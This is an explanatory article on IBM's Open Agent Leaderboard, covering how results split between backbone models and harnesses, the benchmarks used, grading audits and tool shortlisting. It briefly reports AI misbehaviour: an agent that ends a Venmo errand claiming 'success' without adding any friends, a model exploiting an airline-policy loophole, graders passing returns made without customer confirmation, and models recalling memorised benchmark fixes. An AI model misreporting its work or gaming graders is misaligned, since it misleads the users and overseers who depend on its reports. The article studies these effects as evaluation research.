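# IBM's Open Agent Leaderboard: how much an AI agent's results depend on its model and how much on its design

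## What IBM tested and what it reported

The Open Agent Leaderboard is a public ranking of AI agents that IBM Research launched on 18 May 2026. An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions towards a goal, such as looking up an order or editing a file. IBM tested five designs of that software with five language models on six sets of tasks. It reported that the choice of model explains 27.8% of the variance in performance, a measure of how spread out the results are, and the agent's design explains 0.5%. Neither factor on its own explains the remaining 71.7%.

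Both percentages are IBM's own figures and have not been checked against the study itself. Elron Bandel's launch post, *The Open Agent Leaderboard* (2026), describes the finding without giving either percentage. It says model choice is "still the dominant factor", but the agent around the model "is already starting to change the outcome". As evidence of the agent's effect, Bandel cites the top three places on the leaderboard, which Claude Opus 4.5 holds with three different agent designs and average success rates of 73%, 67% and 66%. A seven-point gap between designs seems hard to reconcile with a variance share of 0.5%, although both can be true.

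### One customer-service request

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service agents, supplies three of IBM's six task sets. In one example task, a customer contacts a phone company because his phone has shown "No Service" for several hours. A second language model plays the customer, "John Smith", from a script, and a small program simulates the phone. Before the conversation starts, the test software switches the phone to airplane mode and unseats its SIM card. The agent has to discover both faults.

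The software around the agent's model first sends it a prompt with its role, the company's rules and a list of tools. On each turn the model may write to the customer or call a tool, but not both. Its first output is a question about who is calling. Smith gives a name and number, and the model then outputs a tool call, which consists of the function name get_customer_by_phone and that number. A language model only produces text, so the software has to read the call and run the lookup on the company's simulated database. It then adds the resulting record (customer C1001, account active) to the model's input for the next turn.

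The loop then repeats. The model asks Smith to check for airplane mode and signal bars. The phone's status shows airplane mode on and an invalid SIM card, but Smith mentions only the airplane mode and the missing signal. Switching airplane mode off does not help. The model asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone does not recognise it, and suggests taking it out and putting it back. Four signal bars appear, and Smith ends the conversation. Barres and colleagues also run the same task without a customer, in which case the agent controls the phone and ends the run itself. Exgentic, the software IBM uses to run its tests, also stops a run at 100 steps by default.

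The language model in this loop is the *backbone model*. The *harness* is everything else on the agent's side: the prompt, the tools, the memory of earlier turns, and the loop that carries out calls and returns results. Smith, the phone and the company's database are part of the test, so they belong to neither. IBM calls the harness the agent architecture, and many researchers call it a scaffold. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, also records a narrower sense, in which the scaffold is the instructions and tools and the harness is only the loop. The broad sense, in which an agent is a model plus a harness, fits IBM's experiment better because IBM swaps whole designs in and out.

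A *configuration* is one harness paired with one backbone model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one configuration when it runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and another when it runs on GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. Smith's call counts as solved if the phone's service status is "connected", regardless of what the agent wrote. A configuration's *success rate* is the share of tasks it solves under the benchmark's grading rule.

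A grader can wrongly pass or wrongly fail an agent. In *τ-bench* (2024), the forerunner of the benchmark above, the grader checks for the expected database changes, so an agent can pass after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, even though the result was better for the customer. The simulated customers also make mistakes, and Barres and colleagues put their error rate at 16% in the telecom tasks and 40% in the older retail tasks, with critical error rates of 6% and 12%.

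### IBM's question: can one agent do many kinds of work?

IBM built the leaderboard to find out whether the same agent can handle many kinds of work, each with its own tools and rules, without customisation for each one. Bandel describes a general agent as one that "you can drop into a new setting and have it just work". Generality is a matter of degree and depends partly on cost, because an agent that can do everything at a ruinous price is not usefully general. IBM therefore reports cost alongside success. It tuned none of the agents for a particular benchmark, but the settings are unfamiliar to them only in that sense, since all six benchmarks are established and public.

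Beyond this project, *Agentic Systems Should Be General*, a position paper on IBM Research's site, criticises developing agents around narrow benchmarks and calls for agents that adapt to settings as different as computer terminals, web interfaces and robots' physical surroundings.

Published scores are often listed by model, which doesn't show how much of an agent's result depends on its design. A model needs a harness to do tasks such as looking up a customer, so every such score also reflects a harness, and model developers often adjust the prompts and test environment to each benchmark. A model with high scores in coding, web research and customer service may have been tested in three different agents. A buyer couldn't use those scores to judge how any one of those agents performs on all three jobs.

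Part of the trouble is that benchmark designers usually had one kind of agent in mind, according to *Ready For General Agents?*, a 2026 blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR. A customer-service benchmark is built for an agent that writes messages, while a browser benchmark is built for one that clicks and scrolls. HAL, a collection of nine benchmarks, lets researchers swap the model easily but keeps a fixed agent set-up for each benchmark. Harbor, another framework, can run the same agent on many tasks, but only through a command line, which is not how every agent normally works. The post concluded that no existing framework could run any agent on any benchmark in the agent's own way of working, which IBM's project attempts to do.

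The ICLR post compares two agents running Claude 4 Sonnet on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. The specialised SWE-Agent, which has more than 4,000 lines of code, scored 67% at about $2.50 per task. Mini SWE-Agent, which has 131 lines, scored 65% at about $0.37 per task. A ranking that lists only the model and not the harness would give both agents a single entry, so buyers couldn't see the sevenfold difference in cost.

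The other comparison comes from ASTA Bench, a benchmark for scientific research. A specialised system, ASTA-v0, scored 53% at $3.40 per task, and a simple general agent scored 44% at $0.31. The general agent uses GPT-5, while ASTA-v0 uses five other models, so the nine-point gap may come from the harness, the models or both.

### Five harnesses, five models, six benchmarks

IBM ran every harness with every model on every benchmark. Five harnesses and five models make 25 configurations, and testing each on six benchmarks gives 150 results. Because IBM tested every combination, an analyst can average over the models to compare harnesses, and over the harnesses to compare models. The variance shares are based on such comparisons.

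Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro are closed models, which customers can use only through their makers' services. The other two backbone models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters.

The five harnesses are Claude Code, OpenAI Solo, Smolagent, ReAct, and ReAct with tool shortlisting. OpenAI Solo uses OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, and Smolagent comes from Hugging Face's smolagents library. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. The shortlisting version adds one step, which picks out the relevant tools before the model chooses an action, so the set contains four distinct designs and a variant.

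The benchmarks also overlap. Three of the six are the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench, which cover customer service and technical support, so an agent that is good at following a company's rules in conversation has an advantage in the overall average. The other three are SWE-bench Verified (software repair), AppWorld (errands across everyday apps) and BrowseComp+ (web research).

A full grid also includes pairings that no vendor designed. According to the Hugging Face glossary, Claude Code is tightly coupled to Anthropic's own models, but IBM also ran it on GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. This is a fair test of generality, but it may underrate a harness that its maker tuned for one family of models. Surprisingly, the top configuration on the leaderboard combines OpenAI's harness with Anthropic's model.

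Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard Data* has a row for each of the 150 combinations, with the success rate, average cost per task in dollars and average number of steps. The public ranking combines these rows into one line per configuration, with an average over the six benchmarks.

All five models were recent when IBM tested them, but newer ones have since replaced them at the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By mid-August, Claude Opus 5 was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena (2026), a site that ranks models on users' own agent tasks. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on everyday tasks in November, and GPT-6 Astra came first, about a point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. IBM's success rates therefore describe an earlier generation of models, and the 150 results cannot show whether the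 balance between model and harness has shifted with the newer ones.

### From first version to public launch

The first version of the leaderboard covered only the three closed models, with the same five harnesses and six benchmarks, for a total of 90 results. Exgentic describes this version in its notes on the data but gives no date for it. IBM then added DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which account for the other 60 results.

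Some of this was public before the official launch. The documentation of Exgentic version 0.3.5, from 19 April 2026, directs readers to a leaderboard on the project's website. Bandel's launch post followed on 18 May, and the Open Agent Leaderboard page on Hugging Face shows that the results file, with all 150 rows, was updated the same day. The post describes the two open-weight models as additions "since launch", where "launch" presumably means that of the earlier version of the leaderboard.

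Exgentic's documentation lists fifteen authors, although the post carries only one name. Bandel and Asaf Yehudai are listed first and Michal Shmueli-Scheuer last. The team released the test software under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and change it, and the results under a similarly permissive data licence. Outside developers can use the software to run their own agents and submit the scores for inclusion.

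The project has also published traces on its Exgentic page. Each trace records one run, with the model's calls, the actions and their results. Wang (2026), in a guide for the software company Braintrust, counts 1,781 traces. Outsiders can use them to look for where a run went wrong, which a table of success rates does not show, and to group runs by model, harness or benchmark for their own analysis.

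## How the same agent is run on six different benchmarks

IBM's agents had to work with six benchmarks that other researchers had built for a particular kind of agent. The benchmarks differ in what an agent can do, how a run ends and what the grader checks. Any of these differences can change a score even when the model and harness stay the same.

### Tasks and grading rules

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. In one, Django, a framework for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The text pattern it used to check usernames ended with a symbol that allows a final line break, and the fix replaces that symbol with a stricter one in two places. An agent gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to write the fix itself.

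Hidden tests then check the agent's change. Some fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works. A change counts only if it passes all of them, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after software engineers had screened 1,699 problems, but had stopped reporting scores on it by February 2026.

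One reason was that many tests reject correct repairs. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. In one case, the tests look for a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working repair that uses another name fails.

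The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the five models IBM tested, reproduced details of original repairs from memory. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 3 Pro, which IBM also tested, reproduced the username repair given only the task's identifier. A model that remembers a repair needs less help from its harness, so harnesses may look more alike on this benchmark than they would on unfamiliar code.

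BrowseComp+ tests how well an agent does research. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, took 830 hard questions from an earlier web-browsing benchmark and replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that every agent searches the same material. One example question asks how many publications an author has. The reference answer is "7", but the evidence may be a personal web page that lists the publications without giving the number, so the agent has to find the page and count them. A language model, GPT-4.1, compares the agent's final answer with the reference.

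Most of the difficulty lies in finding the documents. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. When it had to find them with BM25, a standard keyword search method, it answered 14.6% correctly. A better search engine raised GPT-5's score from 55.9% to 70.1%. The search engine is part of the test set-up, so scores from set-ups with different engines are not comparable, even if the agents are identical.

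AppWorld covers personal errands. It simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo, and fills them with data for about 100 fictional people. According to *ProST* (2025), the apps offer 457 functions, and the benchmark's 750 tasks need about ten function calls on average. One task is to make a user's Venmo friends match the friends in the user's phone by adding some people and removing others. The grader checks the state of the apps' databases, so the agent's closing message does not affect the grade.

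In the airline part of τ²-bench, the simulated customer may want to change a flight or a seat, and in the retail part, the customer may want to return or exchange an order. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent passes these tasks only if the company's database ends up in the right state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. An agent that rebooks the right flight but doesn't tell the customer a required detail therefore fails.

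In the telecom part, the agent succeeds only if the service works, as in the phone example. Telecom customers also have 30 tools of their own for reading and changing the phone's settings, whereas airline and retail customers can only talk. If mobile data fails abroad, for example, the agent may have to enable roaming on the account and then talk the customer through the phone's settings. Barres and colleagues found that success rates fell by around 20 points when models had to guide a customer instead of operating the phone themselves.

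The telecom tasks are also more artificial. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 of them by combining small faults, such as airplane mode and a loose SIM card, and selected 114 with a balanced mix of problems. The retail part has 115 tasks and the airline part has 50. Each airline task is therefore worth two percentage points, so a few grading errors can change the agents' ranking.

### One protocol for six benchmarks

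An agent built for one of these benchmarks usually has that benchmark's conventions written into its instructions. For example, a prompt for SWE-bench Verified in *Dyad* (2026) requires the model to repair the code in a folder called /testbed, save its changes in patch.txt and submit them with one exact command. The model may output only its reasoning and a block of commands for the command line.

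None of this would help an agent serve an airline customer. That task has no folder to repair or patch to submit, and the prompt gives the model no way to write to anyone. Similarly, a customer-service agent whose only tools look up and change bookings couldn't work in a code repository. The number of tools also matters. An airline agent's 12 tools fit easily into a prompt, but AppWorld's 457 functions may not.

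IBM describes every benchmark in the same three parts, which Bandel defines in the Open Agent Leaderboard launch post as the task (what the agent should do), the context (what it should know) and the actions (what it is allowed to do). The benchmark supplies all three, and an adapter, a piece of connecting software, presents them in the form that the harness expects. If a developer instead wrote a new prompt and new connections for every pairing of agent and benchmark, each benchmark would test a slightly different agent.

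For the Venmo errand, the task is the request to make the two friend lists match. The context is any background the agent needs. The actions are the apps' functions, such as search_friends, add_friend and remove_friend, plus a finish action that ends the run.

The adapter changes only how the model calls these actions. In Smolagent, the model writes Python code that calls the functions. ReAct uses structured tool calls like the customer lookup in the phone example. Claude Code connects through MCP, a common standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. In each case, the software carries out the call in the simulated apps and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action.

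*Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data* (Wang, 2026) describes one run of this errand with Claude Opus 4.5. The agent logged in, searched for friends three times and opened two profiles. It then removed about 15 people from the Venmo list and called finish with the status "success". It never called add_friend, although no tool had returned an error.

The benchmark's own grader then grades the run. This run's grade is not public, because the project released the traces without grades. Wang had a language model read the trace, and it marked the run as a failure because the agent had added none of the missing friends. The model did not have access to the final database, so its judgment is weaker evidence than the official grade would be. Still, a ranking based on the status agents reported at the end of their runs would have counted this one as a success.

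Bandel says the adaptation took time because each benchmark makes assumptions that can clash with how an agent works internally. This is also one reason IBM's scores may differ from those on the benchmarks' own leaderboards. A poor score could come from a weak harness or from an awkward connection between a good harness and the benchmark, and the success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

### Exgentic's defaults and the published runs

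Exgentic implements this protocol. A user names a benchmark, an agent, a model and a number of tasks in one command, and the software runs each task as a separate session. Version 0.3.5 can also run a benchmark inside a Docker container, a sealed environment with its own software, so that one installation doesn't interfere with another.

By default, Exgentic stops a session after 100 steps or 100 actions, whichever comes first, and records the status limit_reached. This limit could affect long tasks. Wang counted an average of 88 model calls in 28 of the released software-repair runs, which pair Smolagent with Kimi K2.5. If one call is roughly one step, a limit of 100 would have cut some of these runs short.

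*MAD-OPD* (2026) reports τ²-bench results with a much looser limit of 300 steps and with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the customer. An agent that needs 150 steps to solve a telecom fault could pass in that set-up and fail under Exgentic's defaults.

The model that plays the simulated customer can also vary. In the examples in Exgentic's older documentation, the agent's model also plays the customer, so a GPT-4o agent serves a GPT-4o customer and a Claude agent serves a Claude customer. This would be a poor design for comparing models, because each model would face a different customer, and a confused customer would count against the agent. IBM's launch post and data notes don't show whether the published runs did this or used one customer model throughout.

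The table compares what IBM's launch post and data notes contain with what the software's documentation contains.

| Setting | Published runs | Exgentic's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Harness versions | OpenAI's toolkit 0.7.0, Claude Code 2.1.7, smolagents 1.24.0; Exgentic 0.1.0 for ReAct with shortlisting | Varies with the installation |
| Step and action limits | Consistent across agents, no figures | 100 of each by default |
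| Model playing the customer | No information | The user chooses it |
| Isolation of runs | No information | Docker container optional |
| Model's reasoning effort | No information | Optional setting |
| Search engine in BrowseComp+ | No information | No information |
| Version of τ²-bench | No information | No information |

The limits of 100 are a reasonable guess for the published runs, since the documentation for versions 0.1.2 and 0.3.5 gives the same defaults. There is no similar basis for guessing the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Chen and colleagues raised one small open-weight model's score on BrowseComp+ from 13.4% to 34.6% by changing this setting from low to high. Some harnesses may also ignore the setting, because Exgentic's agents give a warning and continue when they do not support an option.

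The software saves enough information to settle most of these questions. For each run, it stores a copy of the benchmark and agent settings, the overall scores and costs, and a log of warnings. For each session, it stores the settings, the result, and a file that records each step's action and what came back on one line. The agent and the benchmark have separate logs, and the older version also saves τ²-bench conversations as readable transcripts. If IBM published the settings files for all 150 results, outsiders could fill in much of the table's middle column.

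The public results file has columns for planned, total and successful sessions and for the percentage finished. With these, readers can tell a configuration that tried its tasks and failed 40% of them from one whose runs broke off early, which they couldn't do from the success rate alone.

### How grading can fail without an error message

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026), an audit from November 2026, shows how much can go wrong between an agent's last action and its published score. Liu examined the public leaderboards of τ²-bench and HAL, the collection of nine benchmarks, but not IBM's leaderboard. The audit recalculated published results from the stored records, without running any agent or calling any model.

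HAL had tested nine models with two harnesses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. Tool-Calling was written for that benchmark, while the Generalist is HAL's general-purpose agent. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily conclude that making an agent general greatly reduces its performance, which is the question IBM's leaderboard addresses.

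Most of that gap came from runs that were never graded. τ-bench grades a conversation only once it has formally ended, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit. The simulated customer usually did not reply to that message with the stop signal, and in those cases the grader never ran and the software recorded the conversation as a failure. τ-bench graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs and 51% of the Generalist's.

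Liu then replayed the agent's recorded actions in a copy of the airline's database and applied the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which brought it level with Tool-Calling overall. It still trailed with seven of the nine models, usually by only a few points.

The Generalist deserves less credit from the correction than the 13-point gain suggests. Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. On those tasks, a run passes under the rule if it leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did little. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's success rate rose from 28% to 33%. These 23 extra passes are more convincing because in each one the agent had made the required change but the leaderboard had recorded a failure.

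A separate error inflated some of HAL's costs. Its logging software recorded some model calls twice, once for an outer layer of code and once for the inner layer that contacted the model's provider, and HAL added both. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the true usage and 46 had the correct figure. One run of 50 airline tasks was listed at $149.98 but had cost $74.99. Because the error affected only some rows, it changed which agents looked like good value.

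The stored records also misrepresented what the agents did. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final state by running the reference solution in the same simulated system the agent used, and HAL saved the grader's actions as the agent's own. Liu found these actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the record contained the complete correct solution.

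The errors in τ²-bench arose when a newer version of the grader rescored old runs. Release 1.0.0 changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 stored runs, 77 results flipped, and the models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points. In telecom, the scores for four files fell by 59 to 82 points because the software didn't recognise that the agent had worked without a customer. It rebuilt the test without the phone's controls, so the agent's recorded actions on the phone had no effect.

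HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors on their side within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard in October 2026, but left the archived numbers unchanged. By early November, the maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's report.

### Consequences for IBM's τ²-bench results

The 13-point gap does not apply to IBM's leaderboard because it comes from an older benchmark and a harness that IBM did not use. The audit contains no evidence that any of IBM's scores are wrong. The telecom collapse is also unlikely to affect IBM, since it occurred in stored runs that had no customer and were later regraded.

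The cause of the gap is more concerning, because Liu expects similar failures wherever grading depends on how a run ends, and IBM connected the same customer-service tests to five harnesses that end runs in different ways. If one harness often quit before the grader ran, its score would drop on three of the six benchmarks, and readers would mistake a fault in the connection for a weakness in the harness. A better harness could also look average if it lost some of its grades this way.

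Liu recommends that every leaderboard publish the share of runs that reached the grader. IBM's percentage of finished sessions is a similar measure, and an unusually low figure for one harness on τ²-bench would be a reason to read its transcripts. A high figure would be less conclusive, because an agent can finish its part of a run without the run being graded, as happened with the Generalist.

Differences between benchmark versions may also have affected the results, because IBM added the open-weight models after the closed ones. If the team switched to a newer version of τ²-bench in between, the open-weight models were graded under different rules, and part of their gap to the closed models could come from the update. According to *MAD-OPD*, the benchmark's maintainers have corrected more than 75 airline and retail tasks. If all 150 results used the same version, any remaining faults in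 the tasks would at least apply to every configuration.

IBM's cost figures need a separate check because Exgentic can log model calls in more than one place. The same condition led to double counting at HAL, although nobody has shown that it happened here. An outsider with the full logs could add up only the outermost calls and compare the total with the published cost. If the published cost were exactly twice that total, it would suggest the same error.

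## The five agent designs and the effect of tool shortlisting

How much the harness can affect IBM's results depends on how much the five harnesses differ. One AppWorld task, "Send $250 on venmo to Catherine", is enough to compare them. *TabAgent* (Levy, Shlomov and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of one agent's run on this task. The user gives only a first name, so the agent has to find Catherine's contact details in the phone app before paying her on Venmo.

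The agent also has to log in to both apps. In a Spotify task from *ACON* (2025), the agent looked up the user's stored password and logged in to get an access token, which later calls required. Paying Catherine therefore takes at least five calls: two logins, a contact search, the payment and a call that ends the run. The walk-throughs below are illustrations based on each harness's design, not transcripts of IBM's runs.

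### One payment in five harnesses

In plain ReAct, the model's input contains the task, a description of every available tool and the history of the run so far. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical tool description at about 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process). At that rate, descriptions of AppWorld's 457 functions would take up about 91,000 tokens before the agent has done anything.

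The model then outputs a structured call, which might name the contact search and give "Catherine" as the search term. The software runs the call and returns the result. Exgentic's *React* page describes this as a standard loop that works with any model supported by LiteLLM, a library for calling different providers' models.

Errors come back in the same way as results. If the model tries to pay Catherine without the contact details Venmo needs, it gets an error message and can run the contact search on the next turn. The harness doesn't plan ahead or check that the money has gone to the right person.

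ReAct with tool shortlisting is the same loop with a filter that chooses which tools to give the model. Exgentic's *React + Shortlisting* page says the filter runs at each step. On the first turn, the model might get the phone app's login and contact search but none of Spotify's functions. If the filter leaves out the contact search, no error message appears, because the model doesn't call functions that aren't on its list.

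With Smolagent, the model writes Python. A single program can log in to the phone app, find Catherine, log in to Venmo and send the money, using variables to pass access tokens and contact details between calls. ReAct needs several turns for this. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), many models can request several tool calls in one turn. A ReAct agent could therefore log in to both apps at once, but it would still have to wait for the contact search before it could pay.

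Code saves more turns on longer tasks. Levy and colleagues report that AppWorld tasks involve 8 to 10 different functions on average but more than 40 calls, and as many as 649. (*ProST*'s figure of about ten calls per task probably counts each function once.) A short Python loop can replace dozens of ReAct turns. Under Exgentic's default limits, this helps an agent stay under the cap of 100 steps, but not the cap of 100 actions if every call inside a program counts as an action.

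But a program can fail halfway. Suppose it sends the $250 and then crashes on the next line. The model gets the Python error, corrects the line and reruns the whole program, and Catherine receives $500. A program that does everything at once may also pay the first of two Catherines in the contact list. The model can avoid this by printing the search results before writing the payment step, but that gives up some of the saving.

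Claude Code is a finished product that normally comes with its own tools for editing files and running commands, which are of little use for paying Catherine. It gets AppWorld's functions through MCP and calls them one or several at a time. When a conversation grows too long, it replaces the earlier part with a summary.

Anthropic's change log for Claude Code shows that the version IBM tested, 2.1.7, was the first to search for tools by default. If the descriptions of MCP tools exceed 10% of the context window, the maximum length of a model's input, Claude Code leaves them out and gives the model a search tool instead. AppWorld's 91,000 tokens would exceed that threshold in any context window below about 900,000 tokens. The model would then have to search for something like "phone contacts" before it could look up Catherine. IBM's launch post does not mention this feature, but if it was active,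 two of the five harnesses had a form of shortlisting.

After a failed tool call, the model gets the error and can try again, as in ReAct. But Claude Code is a large program with its own bugs. Version 2.1.9 fixed a bug that made long sessions with parallel tool calls fail, and 2.1.7 probably still had it. Any run that failed this way would have lowered Claude Code's score in IBM's test, although users who updated would no longer have the problem.

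OpenAI Solo is the hardest of the five to tell apart from ReAct. Exgentic's *OpenAI Solo* page describes it as a single agent with tools and structured outputs, meaning that the model's output follows a fixed format. Exgentic's documentation also lists an OpenAI agent that gets its tools through MCP, presumably the same one. It would pay Catherine much as ReAct would, by making a call, getting the result and making another call. Yet with Claude Opus 4.5 it averages 73%, against 62% for ReAct with shortlisting. The cause must be something missing from these short descriptions, such as the wording of the prompts, how results are presented to the model or how a run ends.

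### Why a model may do better with fewer tools

Paying Catherine takes only a few of AppWorld's 457 functions, but plain ReAct sends the model all their descriptions again on every turn. Over 40 turns, that adds up to more than 3.6 million tokens. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but a filter that changes the list of functions at each step can lose some of that discount.

A long list also makes mistakes more likely. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names. In AppWorld, for example, Spotify and the phone app both have a login function. The functions of Splitwise, AppWorld's bill-sharing app, could also look relevant to a request about money.

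Repantis and colleagues found that even small differences in the length of a tool list can matter. They compared fixed lists of five tools with lists that a small program shortened or lengthened for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time with the variable lists and 87.1% with the fixed ones. The gap was larger when the right tool was on the list but not at the top: 76.8% with the variable lists and 60.9% with the fixed ones.

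### How a shortlist is made and what it can miss

The simplest filter ranks tools by the words their descriptions share with the request. Another common method turns the request and each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and picks the tools nearest the request. *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs* (2025) uses this method. A language model can also choose the tools. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has a component that makes a separate model call to do this. Developers can cap the number of tools and name some that must always be included.

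All of these filters have the same difficulty with Catherine's payment. The request mentions Venmo and an amount of money, so Venmo's payment functions are easy to find, but it doesn't mention a phone or a contact list. In the run that Levy and colleagues reproduce, a language model inferred from the proper name that the agent would need the phone app, which a keyword search can't do.

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) proposes a filter that takes this into account. It uses a record of the information each tool requires and produces. If the payment function requires Catherine's contact details and the contact search produces them, the filter can offer the contact search first and hold back the payment function until the agent has the details. But someone has to write a record for every tool, and a wrong record could hide a tool that the agent needs.

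Levy and colleagues tested the simpler filters on five of AppWorld's apps by counting how many of the tools an agent had used in successful runs appeared in each filter's top nine. Keyword ranking found 54% to 74% of them, depending on the app, and an off-the-shelf filter based on meaning found 53% to 96%. The filters ranked the tools of only one app at a time, 91 at most, so choosing from all 457 would probably be harder. A classifier that Levy and colleagues trained on the agent's successful runs found at least 92% in every app.

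Making the list longer helps only a little. In a collection of 370 functions, Repantis and colleagues found the right one among the top 20 keyword matches for 87.5% of requests and among the top 50 for 90.8%. Each of those requests needed only one function. If a task needs four and the filter has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it finds all four only about 66% of the time.

An agent that can't find Catherine's details might guess an address, pay someone else with the same name or give up. Filtering the tools at every step gives it another chance to find them, but only if the filter considers what has happened since the request. Once the model has written that it needs Catherine's contact details, even a keyword filter that reads that sentence could find the contact search tool. If the filter reads only the original request, it will return the same list every time. Exgentic's page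 on the harness doesn't specify which text its filter uses, how it ranks the tools or how many it keeps.

The filter can also be slow and expensive. In CUGA, an IBM agent that Levy and colleagues studied, each shortlisting call to GPT-5.4 took 7.5 seconds and cost about five cents, while the trained classifier took about three milliseconds and cost almost nothing. CUGA solved 27.1% of 24 AppWorld tasks with the classifier and 29.2% with GPT-5.4, but 24 tasks are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

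### IBM's result for shortlisting

According to the Open Agent Leaderboard launch post, shortlisting improved performance for every model tested and turned some failing configurations into viable ones. The post doesn't say how large the improvements were or which configurations had been failing.

It isn't clear how many models "every model" covers. The claim may date from the first version of the leaderboard, which covered only the three closed models, according to Exgentic's notes on the data. Readers can check this in the results file, which should have one row for ReAct and one for ReAct with shortlisting for each model on each benchmark, or 30 pairs of rows for the five models.

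Most of the benefit of shortlisting probably comes from AppWorld. Levy and colleagues count 38 tools in the three customer-service benchmarks combined, so shortlisting can remove little there, and software repair and web research require only a few tools. If shortlisting raised a model's success rate by 30 points on AppWorld and had no effect elsewhere, its average over the six benchmarks would rise by five points. The gain on AppWorld would matter to a buyer with hundreds of tools but not to one with a dozen.

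A technical limit may also explain the failing configurations. If 457 tool descriptions don't fit in a model's context window, or if its provider limits the number of tools in a request, plain ReAct fails before the model chooses a tool. Shortlisting would then produce a large gain by getting around the limit, and the gain wouldn't be evidence that the model chooses better from a short list. The error logs of the failed runs would show whether either limit caused the failures.

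Still, the two versions of ReAct provide the cleanest comparison of harnesses on the leaderboard. Both use LiteLLM, the same loop and the same form of tool call, so with the same model, a consistent difference between them most likely comes from the filter. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes IBM's test as a controlled ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component and leaves the rest alone. But chance can affect the result, particularly on the airline benchmark, which has 50 tasks.

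Comparing Claude Code with Smolagent is much less informative because they differ in their prompts, in how they present tools, in whether the model writes tool calls or Python programs, and in how they handle long histories. With Claude Opus 4.5, their average success rates are 67% and 66%. Perhaps none of these differences matters much, or perhaps writing Python gains Smolagent several points and Claude Code makes them up by handling long runs better. To find out whether Python helps, IBM would need two versions of one harness that differ only in whether the model writes tool calls or Python, and the leaderboard has no such pair.

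### Designs that IBM did not test

Each of the five harnesses is built around one main agent, and IBM tuned none of them to a benchmark. These choices make the comparison fair to general-purpose agents but exclude several designs that might have produced larger differences.

One is a team of agents, which is how CUGA works. In the run for Catherine's payment, one agent identified the apps and another began to divide up the task. CUGA did better on AppWorld than the other open-source agents that Levy and colleagues examined, but IBM did not include it among the five. The omission may matter for Kimi K2.5 in particular, because Moonshot trained the model to break tasks down for several agents to work on at once (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*), and the five harnesses give it little opportunity to do so. Claude Code is a partial exception because it can start helper agents, but Anthropic added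 its feature for agent teams only in version 2.1.32.

The agents IBM tested also had no memory between tasks. Claude Code added automatic memory in version 2.1.32, too late for the test. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), an AppWorld agent receives notes from its past runs, with an instruction to reuse the functions and steps that worked but never the values or IDs. After one payment to a friend, such an agent could know to start with the phone app, but if it ignored the instruction, it could send Catherine's money to the previous recipient. Because memory can help or hurt an agent, its absence doesn't necessarily lower IBM's scores, but we can't learn from the results how much memory matters.

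IBM deliberately left out harnesses built for a single domain because it wanted to measure generality. Rodionov's experiments suggest that this choice affects scores. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover, a general agent scored lower than one designed for the benchmark, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. The specialised harness contained no extra rules or solutions and differed mainly in how it organised the work. Rodionov then added just one part of it to the general agent, a script that decides when to restart a game, and this closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap.

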